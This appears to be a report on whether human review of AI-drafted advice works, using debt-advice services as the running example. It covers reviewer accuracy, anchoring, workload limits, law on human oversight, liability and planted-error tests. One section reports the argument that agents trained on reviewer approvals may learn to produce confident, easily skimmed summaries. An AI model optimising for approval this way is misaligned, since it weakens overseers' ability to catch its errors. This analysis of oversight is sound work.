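Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In a smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

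AI agents did almost all of the searching and data extraction for this analysis, and the researchers checked only small samples of the work, so it probably contains some errors. But the findings resemble those of the same team's 2024 analysis of the 106 experiments mentioned earlier, most of which used older kinds of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in the 2024 analysis, the person and the AI together outperformed the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was the stronger of the two, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

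*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that illustrates this shortfall. Doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors working without it.

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) worked out exactly when a person and an AI together can be more accurate than either alone. Suppose the AI is more accurate than the person, and the person never changes an answer they both agree on. The combination then beats both of them if and only if the person's overrides are right more often than they are wrong, because each good override adds one right answer to the AI's total and each bad one takes one away.

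Campagner and colleagues found that people working with AI did better than either alone in three of seven clinical studies. When radiologists reading knee scans disagreed with the AI and kept their own view, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. Their final accuracy was 77%, below the AI's 80%. When specialists looking at video of growths in the bowel kept their own view, they were right 954 times and wrong 251 times. Their final accuracy was 80%, above both their unaided 77% and the AI's 73%.

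In the four studies where the combination failed, the AI was more accurate than the people. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. A simpler explanation, as with g-AMIE, is that a more accurate AI leaves reviewers fewer mistakes to correct.

One option is to have the person and the software do different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI divided the work this way, although other differences between the studies may explain this. In a debt service, the software could check the arithmetic and the benefit rules while the adviser asks the tenant about arrears and lost income. If the adviser also has to check the software's answer, several remedies might help.

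### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An AI's answer can influence even experienced reviewers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

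*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's. This should prevent anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see.

There is mixed evidence that reviewers do better when they form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. In the randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first did better than clinicians with conventional resources by 9.9 percentage points, and those who saw it after forming their own did better by 6.8. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance.

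People who have already made up their minds are also hard to persuade. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found that people who disagreed with an AI switched to its answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. The bankers in the savings-bank experiment judged each loan first and didn't end up more accurate than the model either.

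Judging first therefore seems to reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. It makes most sense where the software is weak or the reviewer has information the software lacks. It also takes longer, because the adviser has to work out an answer instead of reading one. A debt service could reserve it for cases such as a threatened eviction, and ask the adviser to write just two lines before seeing the draft.

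Doctors at work may be less suggestible than the radiologists were. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, doctors who received a chatbot's assessment wrote notes much like those of doctors who didn't. That is evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would also look alike if the doctors had ignored the chatbot.

### A second person as tiebreaker

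Berger and colleagues propose a procedure in which nobody has to judge the AI's advice. One person and the AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's advice.

The researchers calculated what this procedure would have produced on ten existing datasets, rather than running it live. The datasets contained over 41,000 human decisions on matters such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. In all ten, the procedure was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points on average.

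The improvement came from cases where the first person was wrong and the AI was right. The tiebreaker sided with the AI in 71% of these, about twice as often as people changed their minds after seeing its advice. But when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. The procedure still improved results overall because the AI was right in 77% of all cases.

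A formula shows when a tiebreaker is worthwhile. Let *p* be each person's accuracy and *a* the AI's. If their mistakes are unrelated, the accuracy of the procedure is

*p* × *a* + *p*² × (1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*) × *a* × *p*.

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, the AI is wrong but both people are right. In the third, the first person is wrong but the AI and the tiebreaker are right.

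If people are right 75% of the time and the AI 80%, the formula gives a combined accuracy of 86%, which is better than either alone. If the AI is right 95% of the time instead, the combined accuracy is 92%, which is worse than the AI alone. Real results will usually be lower than the formula predicts, because people and AI systems tend to get the same cases wrong.

The procedure works only for questions with two possible answers. It could settle whether a tenant qualifies for help with rent, but not what the tenant should say to a landlord. It also takes a lot of staff time, since someone has to judge every case from scratch and a second person has to judge between a fifth and a half of them. Berger and colleagues suggest using the most experienced staff as tiebreakers, so that they spend their time on the disputed cases.

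### Exact quotations from the source

A reviewer can check a claim more easily with the relevant rule on the screen. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 members of the public to check AI answers about science articles. Of these answers, 30% were wrong. Some participants got the full article and some got three relevant passages. The rest got an explanation that the researchers had prompted an AI to write in support of the answer.

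The last two columns of this table are estimates, calculated from the average accuracy and acceptance rates in the study.

| What the participant saw | Time per answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 26% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 19% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 60% | 2% |

All three groups had an overall accuracy between 81% and 86%, and the differences could be due to chance. But they made very different mistakes. The explanations led people to accept most of the wrong answers, whereas the passages made them more cautious, sometimes too cautious. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, people with the full text did significantly better than those with an AI explanation. A reviewer should therefore see the key passage first and be able to open the whole document.

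Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI helped people more when it gave an explanation. That could be because explanations make people accept more answers, which raises accuracy when the AI is usually right. Explanations are much less suitable for a reviewer whose job is to catch the AI's errors.

A link to the source isn't enough, because people often don't open it. Both *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) and *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) cite studies that found this. Unopened links may also make an answer look more credible, according to the second paper. Citations can help when people use them. In an experiment in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations tended to make people believe correct statements more and incorrect ones less.

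A quotation can be genuine without fully supporting the claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 questions about medical guidelines and support each claim with an exact quotation. Most models attached a genuine quotation to over 90% of their claims, but even the best models fully supported only 72–78%. Claude Opus 5 gave genuine quotations for 98% of its claims but fully supported only 37%, usually because the quotation covered just part of the claim. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for more quotations, the share of its claims that were fully supported rose to 85%.

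Software can check the wording, so the reviewer should concentrate on whether the quotation covers this client. A genuine line saying that low-income tenants may get help with rent doesn't show that this tenant qualifies. Gosciak and colleagues suggest giving caseworkers exact quotations from policy documents and are now studying whether citations improve their accuracy.

### Enough time to check properly

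None of this works if reviewers are too busy to read. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the limit as a simple condition. If *V* is the number of drafts that need review, *L* the time it takes to review one properly and *C* the reviewers' available time, real review is possible only when

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*.

In the earlier example, approving 200 drafts a day took ten hours. If the service has two reviewers who can each read carefully for four hours a day, they have time for only 160 drafts. They must either leave the other 40 unread or read all 200 too quickly.

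Rushed review can also make the service look better than it is. If 20 of the 200 drafts are wrong and careful reviewers catch 60% of the errors, they record 12 and miss eight. If rushed reviewers catch only 30%, they record six and miss 14. A manager who sees recorded errors fall by half may conclude that the software has improved and give the reviewers more drafts.

*Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of reviewers' workload, predicts that reviewers with a long queue will check only the drafts that look riskiest. If the drafts are also getting worse, reviewers will check less when they should check more. A service should therefore set a daily limit on drafts for each reviewer and slow the release of drafts when reviewers reach it. It also shouldn't pay reviewers per approved draft.

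Choosing the right software can reduce the reviewer's work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's output and 29.6% of the other's. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), all the AI advisers were right 66% of the time. People were more likely to outperform both the AI and their unaided selves when the adviser's confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones well.

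Reviewers also need to know what to look for. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. For a debt adviser, "Does this look right?" is a generic check. Recalculating the arrears and comparing each deadline with the letter it came from would be better.

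### Giving reasons for agreeing

Many systems let a reviewer approve a draft with one click but require a written reason for changing it. This makes approval easier for a tired reviewer. Requiring a reason for changes still makes sense where reviewers tend to spoil good drafts, as the doctors who edited g-AMIE's diagnoses sometimes did. But the service should also require a reason for approval, so that approving a draft takes as much work as changing it.

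Mitchell and colleagues suggest questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" For the tenant's draft, a good answer would be "that the rent isn't already in arrears". This is useful even if the draft is right, because the adviser then knows what to ask on the phone. A reviewer who answers "looks fine" probably hasn't thought about the question.

This remedy has weaker direct evidence than tiebreakers or source passages. Mitchell and colleagues base it on research into "cognitive forcing", which means making people think analytically when they decide. They also note that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. If reviewers have to write a reason 200 times a day, they will soon paste in the same sentence each time. A service should ask for reasons only in important cases and perhaps in a small random sample of the others.

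### Practice that keeps skills alive

A reviewer who only approves drafts may gradually lose the ability to write one. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets at taking over when it fails. The problem may be worse for trainees, who might never acquire the skill.

Evidence that generative AI causes lasting loss of skill is still limited. Mitchell and colleagues cite an early study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain areas. This doesn't show that they had become worse writers, let alone that debt advisers would become worse at their jobs. Berger and colleagues cite stronger reasons for concern from navigation, where people who rely on GPS learn routes more slowly and less accurately. Research on education is mixed, with some benefits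 when people use AI intermittently or try a problem themselves first.

The obvious precaution is regular work without AI, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend along with breaks and rotation between tasks. A debt service could give each adviser two unaided cases a week and let them compare their answers with the software's afterwards. Trainees should probably do many more, and start before they see any of the software's drafts. The comparison takes extra time, but it teaches advisers which mistakes the software tends to make, something the Los Angeles caseworkers had no way to learn.

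### Do capable AI agents push people out of review?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these problems will get worse as AI agents become more capable. An agent is an AI system that carries out many steps by itself, such as filling in a benefit claim and submitting it. People may get so many approval requests that they stop reading what they approve. Since most requests are routine, people get used to judging quickly and find it hard to slow down for an unusual one. They also do less of the work themselves and lose the knowledge needed to spot a mistake.

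Training could then reinforce this tendency of oversight to make reviewers worse at reviewing. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, they may end up rewarding agents for confident summaries that are easy to skim.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people won't adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions, and because agents are improving too quickly for people to adjust. They agree with others that better explanations and activity logs would help, but they don't expect these to solve the problem, because people rarely examine every detail and an explanation can itself be wrong or persuade people too easily.

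A third objection is that well-aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people intend, won't need supervision. One reply is that nobody has shown this yet. Another is that developers often train such systems on human ratings, which become less reliable if the raters are tired or too trusting.

Experiments provide good evidence that people accept wrong suggestions, but much of the evidence about fatigue with agents comes from programmers' own accounts. The training loop is possible, but Mitchell and colleagues don't report a case of it.

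The caseworker experiment suggests another reply, that people could stop doing some kinds of review without any loss. If a reviewer corrects two wrong answers but makes 24 right ones wrong, clients would be better off without that check. The service still needs people to find out what the software doesn't know, such as that the tenant's employer cut their hours again last week. Advisers could stop checking the kinds of answers the software reliably gets right and spend the time calling clients. They would then keep working on real cases and be better prepared to take over if the software began to fail.

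## Meeting legal duties and settling who is responsible

Before a debt service stops checking some kinds of answer, it has to find out whether the law requires the check. Few laws in this area require anyone to read advice before the user sees it. Most require that the user can ask for a person, that a person takes part in a decision about the user, or that a person supervises the system.

### A person on request

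Since 19 June 2026, EU countries have had to give people who buy financial services online a right to deal with a human. The right comes from Directive 2023/2673, the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2011/83/EU* (2023). A firm must explain a product well enough for the customer to judge whether it suits their needs and finances. If the firm uses online tools to do this, the customer can ask for a person before signing the contract and, "in justified cases", afterwards. In a dispute, the firm must prove that it complied.

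The directive's recitals, which are explanatory notes that guide courts, give chatbots and robo-advice (software that recommends investments) as examples of fully automated tools. According to the recitals, help from a person before the contract must be free, but the firm only has to provide it during business hours. Justified cases after the contract could include a renewal, major difficulties for the customer, or terms that need more explanation.

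Ireland put the directive into national law on 3 July 2026, more than six months late. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026), the Irish regulations also make it an offence to run a deceptive or manipulative website, punishable by a fine or imprisonment. A firm that hides its "speak to a person" link behind six menus might also be breaking that rule.

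The right to a person has wide exceptions. If another EU law on a particular financial service has its own rules about explaining the product, only those rules apply. The directive gives the laws on mortgages, investments and insurance distribution as examples. A customer of an investment robo-adviser may therefore not have this right, even though the directive's recitals mention robo-advice. EU consumer credit law also has its own rules on explanations, so the right probably doesn't cover most credit cards. Someone opening an ordinary bank account through a chatbot has a clearer claim to it.

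The directive also sets no maximum wait for a person and doesn't require that person to have any qualifications. They act for the firm and have to explain its product, so a salesperson could fill the role. If the tenant lived in Dublin, the directive would give them no right to speak to a person when using ChatGPT or a charity's debt chatbot, because neither is selling them a financial service.

California instead sets a deadline for connecting customers to a person. From 1 January 2027, its law AB 1609 will apply to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *California legislation end of session check in*, these businesses must let customers request a human agent through their website during business hours. They must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or schedule an appointment within one business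 day. Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, gives the penalties as up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

The Office of Assemblymember Zbur (2026), the bill's author, argued that automated systems often struggle when a case needs judgment, flexibility or empathy. A district of the Communications Workers of America sponsored the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A union presumably has an interest in keeping human staff on the phones. An earlier version of the bill set a five-minute limit, which Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticized as too rigid because the number of requests naturally goes up and down.

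Queueing arithmetic supports part of that objection and shows why a law like this should exempt small services. Suppose one adviser can handle six requests an hour and five arrive. Under the same assumptions as the earlier queue example, about 65% of users wait longer than 15 minutes. If ten advisers share a single queue of 50 requests an hour, each is just as busy, but only about 4% of users wait that long. A bank could therefore meet the 15-minute limit fairly comfortably, while a charity with one adviser on duty would miss it for most users.

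New York City proposed its own rule on 20 October 2026. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that the rule would cover any company doing business in the city, with fines of $525 for a first violation, rising to $3,500 for a third. The city scheduled a public hearing for 19 November and set no date for the rule to take effect, so businesses don't have to comply yet. City officials called the proposal the first of its kind in the country, although California's governor had signed AB 1609 a few weeks earlier.

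*Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that, under the draft, the city would presume a business is breaking the rule if it offers no way to reach a person, unless the business shows otherwise. Customers would have to be able to reach a person in a single step, such as pressing 0, and be given an estimated wait. When nobody is free or the queue is unreasonably long, the business could offer an alternative, such as a contact form or a callback with a stated timeframe.

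According to Brinsa, businesses would also have to count the automated conversations they resolved without a person and the repeat contacts from customers who had used the system within the past three days. The second figure helps check the first, though it misses people who give up.

### A person in the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

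Most advice falls outside Article 22 because the user makes the decision. When a chatbot tells the tenant to pay the rent first, the tenant can ignore it. The distinction is sensible in law but awkward in practice, because a frightened tenant may follow the chatbot as closely as a bank clerk follows a credit score.

Advice to an organisation, however, can legally count as a decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. The same reasoning could apply to a charity whose software scores applicants for a hardship fund. If staff almost always follow the score, the software may legally be making the decision, even though a person signs the letter.

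An organisation can't avoid Article 22 just by having someone sign off on automated decisions. Guidelines from European data protection authorities require meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. A reviewer who sees only the score, or who needs a manager's permission to depart from it, would probably not meet that standard. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement. The Act also lets organisations make more automated decisions than before, provided people can still obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

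These tests concern the reviewer's power and knowledge, but a reviewer with plenty of both can still do badly. The Los Angeles caseworkers were free to reject every suggestion, yet they changed far more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Their involvement would quite likely count as meaningful in law, so a service can't treat legal compliance as evidence that its check helps anyone.

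The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, places a more specific duty on lenders. If a lender uses automated processing to assess whether someone can repay, that person can ask for a human to explain the assessment and review it. They can also put their own case. This is probably more useful to them than a routine sign-off they never see, because they may have information the software lacks, such as that a missed payment was the bank's mistake.

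In the US, Colorado plans to require "meaningful human review" under rules on automated decisions that take effect on 1 January 2027. The state published an interim draft on 6 October 2026. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that businesses will see the final rules only shortly before they have to comply. The Chamber wants at least twelve months to comply, a grace period or staged deadlines. It is a business lobby with an interest in delay, but its practical point is fair because hiring and training reviewers takes time. Colorado's attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but this doesn't bind later enforcement.

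### A person supervising the system

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

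These articles cover both the tool and the workplace, which is better than regulating either alone, because a stop button is no use to a reviewer whose manager forbids them to press it. But knowing about automation bias is a weak defence against it, and neither article sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

The rules cover only some advice systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. It also includes software that assesses creditworthiness, sets prices for life or health insurance, or triages emergency patients. Some medical software is high-risk because it counts as a medical device. A chatbot that explains tenancy law or helps someone draw up a budget is normally not high-risk.

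Suppose a benefits office in an EU country runs two tools. One answers questions about how to apply, and the other assesses whether each applicant qualifies. The assessment tool is on the high-risk list. The question-answering tool probably isn't, even though a wrong answer from it could stop someone from applying. That person would then never appear in the records of the assessment tool, which is the one the law requires somebody to supervise.

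These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year through amendments in a package called the Digital Omnibus. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A separate duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system has applied since August 2026 and also covers ordinary chatbots.

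### Therapy and licensed professionals

Some US states go further for mental health. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that bars anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional can use AI for administrative work, but can't let it have therapeutic conversations with clients or make therapeutic decisions by itself. If AI drafts a treatment plan, the professional has to review and approve it, which makes this one of the few laws that require approval before release. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

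Nevada's 2025 law mainly restricts what companies claim. An AI provider can be fined up to $15,000 for representing its system as capable of providing mental or behavioural health care.

A strict rule protects people from chatbots posing as therapists, and failures like Tessa's make a strong case for one. But it can also keep people from useful treatment. The Therabot trial found large benefits from a chatbot that talked directly to users while clinicians read its replies afterwards. A therapist in Illinois couldn't offer that arrangement, and some people who would have used it may turn to an ordinary chatbot that nobody monitors. It is unclear which effect is larger, because researchers would have to follow people who lost access as well as those the law protected.

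The Illinois law also forbids therapists from using AI to detect clients' emotions or mental states. A debt service isn't offering therapy when its software flags a remark about not sleeping and brings in an adviser. The service should still keep to that role, and not describe the software as counselling or let it attempt treatment.

### Guidance outside regulated advice in the UK

The UK has no general right to speak to a person instead of a chatbot, and the FCA doesn't regulate general-purpose AI tools. The Mills Review, published on 6 July 2026, considered whether these tools should stay outside FCA regulation when so many people ask them about money. It found the existing framework broadly sound but likely to come under strain as AI systems gain autonomy.

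The FCA will review its "regulatory perimeter", the boundary between activities it regulates and those it doesn't. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) gives a timetable of three to six months, so the FCA should finish by about January 2027. The two main regimes for firms inside the boundary stay as they are. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers Regime makes named executives personally accountable for parts of the business. The FCA also plans to publish examples of good and poor practice.

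Extending the boundary to general chatbots would give users some of the protection that many wrongly believe they already have. The main argument against it is that developers might make their chatbots refuse money questions. For the tenant, a refusal could easily be worse than being told to "pay the rent first". A narrower rule might avoid this, for example by requiring a chatbot to answer the question and also refer people with rent arrears to free debt advice.

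Mills also recommends a public-interest service that would use AI to help people understand and make financial decisions, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes outcome of Mills Review on AI-driven change* (2026). This could help people who can't afford an adviser, but it would have all the staffing problems of a private service and probably more users in serious difficulty.

### Who pays when reviewed advice causes harm

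Suppose a debt charity uses software to draft advice for a tenant. The draft omits the deadline for claiming a benefit, and the adviser who approves it doesn't notice. The tenant loses £2,000 as a result and could blame the charity, the adviser or the company that built the software.

The charity is likely to face a claim first because the advice went out in its name. In the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and it refused to pay. It argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, rejected the argument and awarded about C$650 in damages. New York's draft would add a similar principle to the city's rules, so that relying on a technology would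 be no defence to any violation the consumer agency enforces.

One small tribunal's ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and the amount was tiny. The principle is still a good one, because the organisation chose the software, decided how much checking to pay for and can insure itself, while the user could do none of these things.

An adviser who approves bad advice may have been negligent. In many countries an employer has to pay for harm caused by an employee's negligence at work, so the tenant would normally claim against the charity. The adviser is more likely to face discipline, dismissal or, in a licensed profession, loss of the right to practise. A freelance reviewer is more exposed to claims, and should find out before starting whether the service's insurance covers them.

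The developer is the hardest of the three to claim against. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product, and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person can claim without proving that the developer was careless, but must show that the product was defective and caused the harm. The directive covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so the tenant couldn't use it to recover the £2,000. It might help a patient who stayed at home during an asthma attack on the advice of defective medical software.

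The charity may be able to recover money from its supplier, but only if the contract allows it, and suppliers often cap their liability. A small charity has little bargaining power over such terms, but it can at least insist on notice before the supplier changes the model and access to records showing which version produced each draft. Without those records, nobody can establish whether the software, the instructions or the reviewer caused the mistake.

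### When the reviewer takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in automated systems the nearest human can take the blame, even when that person had little control over what happened, and that this protects the technology and the company behind it.

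In Arizona in 2018, for example, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a woman crossing the road with her bicycle. The safety driver had been looking away from the road, and investigators concluded that she had been watching a video on her phone. They also criticised Uber's safety culture and its poor supervision of drivers, and found that the company disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was in control. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

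The driver was at fault, but the idea of a crumple zone can still apply. Uber had given one person the dull job of watching a machine that usually worked, and people are bad at that job for reasons any employer could have looked up. A reviewer with 200 drafts to approve by five o'clock is in a similar position, though the consequences are usually less dramatic.

Reviewers seem to recognise the danger, which worried some of ASHABot's nurse-midwives, for example. If a service makes reviewers personally answerable without giving them time to review, they may reply less often or write a cautious "see a professional" on every draft. Both protect the reviewer but leave the user without useful advice.

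Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions for effective oversight. The person overseeing the system must have enough power over it and its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, enough control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. The employer determines most of this. Knowledge depends on what the screen shows, exhaustion weakens self-control, and paying people per approved draft gives them the wrong intentions.

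For a debt service, fair responsibility would require at least the following:

- The reviewer can see the whole conversation and the sources behind the draft.
- The daily limit on drafts leaves time to read each one, and the reviewer can enforce it.
- The reviewer can reject a draft, contact the user or stop the software without first asking a manager.
- The service has trained the reviewer on the mistakes this software tends to make.
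- The service records what the reviewer saw and how long the queue was, as well as who clicked "approve".
- The service's insurance covers honest mistakes, and the reviewer has this in writing.

The adviser's working conditions are easy to leave out of the record. Most systems log who approved a draft, so an investigator finds that person's name first. If the log also records that the adviser had 45 seconds to review the draft and that the software hadn't displayed the message about arrears, the investigator is much more likely to trace the mistake to the manager who set the quota or the designer of the screen.

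Even the careful reviewers in the earlier example missed eight wrong drafts a day, so a service that disciplines someone for every miss would punish people who were doing their job properly. It would be fairer to compare what each reviewer catches with what trained colleagues catch under the same conditions. Discipline makes sense for someone who approves drafts without opening them, or who ignores a warning that colleagues would have acted on.

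None of this should delay the tenant's compensation. The charity can pay first and argue with its staff and suppliers later.

### Can oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. They can then do harm by making flawed systems look safe enough to use. An agency can point to the official who signs each decision instead of defending its software, and can easily blame that official if something goes wrong.

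The evidence that reviewers often miss errors supports the first part of this argument. The second part, that oversight rules lead organisations to adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected, is harder to prove because nobody can see what an agency would have done without the rule. It is still plausible, because the assurance that a person checks everything is very persuasive in a procurement meeting, and showing that the check doesn't work takes months of data.

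Defenders of oversight can reply that if the rules were scrapped, many organisations would keep the software and drop the reviewer to save the salary, leaving users with nobody to appeal to. People also have reasons other than accuracy to want a human hearing. Someone who loses a benefit may reasonably want to put their case to somebody who can understand it.

That reply works much better for appeals than for routine approval. A person who hears an appeal has the user's objection and often facts the software never had, while a person who approves 200 drafts a day usually has neither. So the value of appeals is a poor reason to keep routine approval where it doesn't catch errors.

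Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision, and then produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public could examine both before the system went live. Small charities would struggle to do this on the scale of a government department, but they could manage a simpler version, in which they don't advertise a human check until they have tested it on cases where they already know the right answer.

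## Testing whether the safety net works

Before advertising its human check, a debt charity can start testing it with old cases from its own files. Experienced advisers choose the cases, remove anything that identifies the client, and agree on how the service should have handled each one.

### Prepared cases before launch

These prepared cases come first because they put no real user at risk. Someone gives each case to the software as a user would, one message at a time, and records whether the case reaches a person. Many of the cases should only hint that a person is needed, as the tenant's remark about not sleeping does. Another user might ask how to set up a payment plan and add "my wife always did this", without saying whether she has died or left. It helps to write such a case with and without the hint, and to run each version several times because a language model's replies vary.

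With 500 prepared cases, the results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Type of case | Cases run | Reached a person | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious need for a person | 100 | 97 | 3 missed escalations |
| Need only hinted at | 100 | 62 | 38 missed escalations |
| No need for a person | 300 | 24 | 24 false escalations |

A charity that wrote only obvious cases would report that its software misses 3%.

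Something like this nearly happened in Verily's test of its health assistant, which missed 28 of 406 urgent cases. Up to five doctors had judged each case without seeing the assistant's advice. Patwardhan reports that the assistant missed only 3 of the 312 urgent cases on which all the doctors agreed (1%), but 25 of the other 94 (27%). If the test had included only unanimous cases, the assistant would have easily met the company's 5% limit. Some of the 25 may not be real mistakes, because a tied vote counted as the more urgent option.

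Verily also set its limits before the test. Every service should do this, because once the results are in, someone will argue that 6.9% is close enough to 5%. The assistant falsely escalated 40 of 364 cases (11%), well below the limit of 30%. As the earlier false-alarm arithmetic showed, a service can tell little about workload from this rate until it knows how few of its real users need a person.

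Public test sets can help check facts. The ODI, a British open data institute, has released CitizenQuery-UK, which tests how language models answer questions about government services. The institute plans to add Welsh. But a service has to write its own escalation cases and test the whole route to a person. Someone should send a few cases through the live system at eleven on a Saturday night and time how long a reviewer takes to open them.

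### Known errors in the reviewer's queue

Sending a draft to a reviewer doesn't help much if the reviewer approves it despite its errors. To find out how often that happens, the service can add drafts with known errors to the ordinary queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

Airports test baggage screeners by adding a stored image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and recording whether the screener spots it. Real weapons are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback, and people tend to miss more of what they seldom see. Some screeners have reported spotting the added images because they looked artificial, so a high score can overstate how well screeners detect real weapons.

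A debt service that plants errors to test its reviewers should copy them from real mistakes its software has made. It should also label the drafts containing them like any other AI draft, because reviewers may treat an error differently if they think an AI made it. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grading error if they believed an AI system had made it.

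Some of the planted errors should be omissions, which may be particularly hard to spot, according to *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers that involved planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers, partly by deleting important passages, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure. Human services can borrow this method, for example by deleting the deadline for claiming a benefit from a draft of debt advice.

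The service also needs to count how often reviewers object to correct drafts. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. If reviewers with those rates fixed every error they caught and spoiled every correct draft they objected to, then by the earlier formula their check would improve the advice only when more than about 19% of the drafts were wrong.

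But the experts in *EduPanel* didn't act on most of their doubts. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. A service should therefore score the draft that would have gone out, not whether the reviewer had doubts about it.

If a reviewer approves a draft with a planted error, the system must block it and send the user the correct version. Reviewers should know that these tests happen, but not which drafts are tests.

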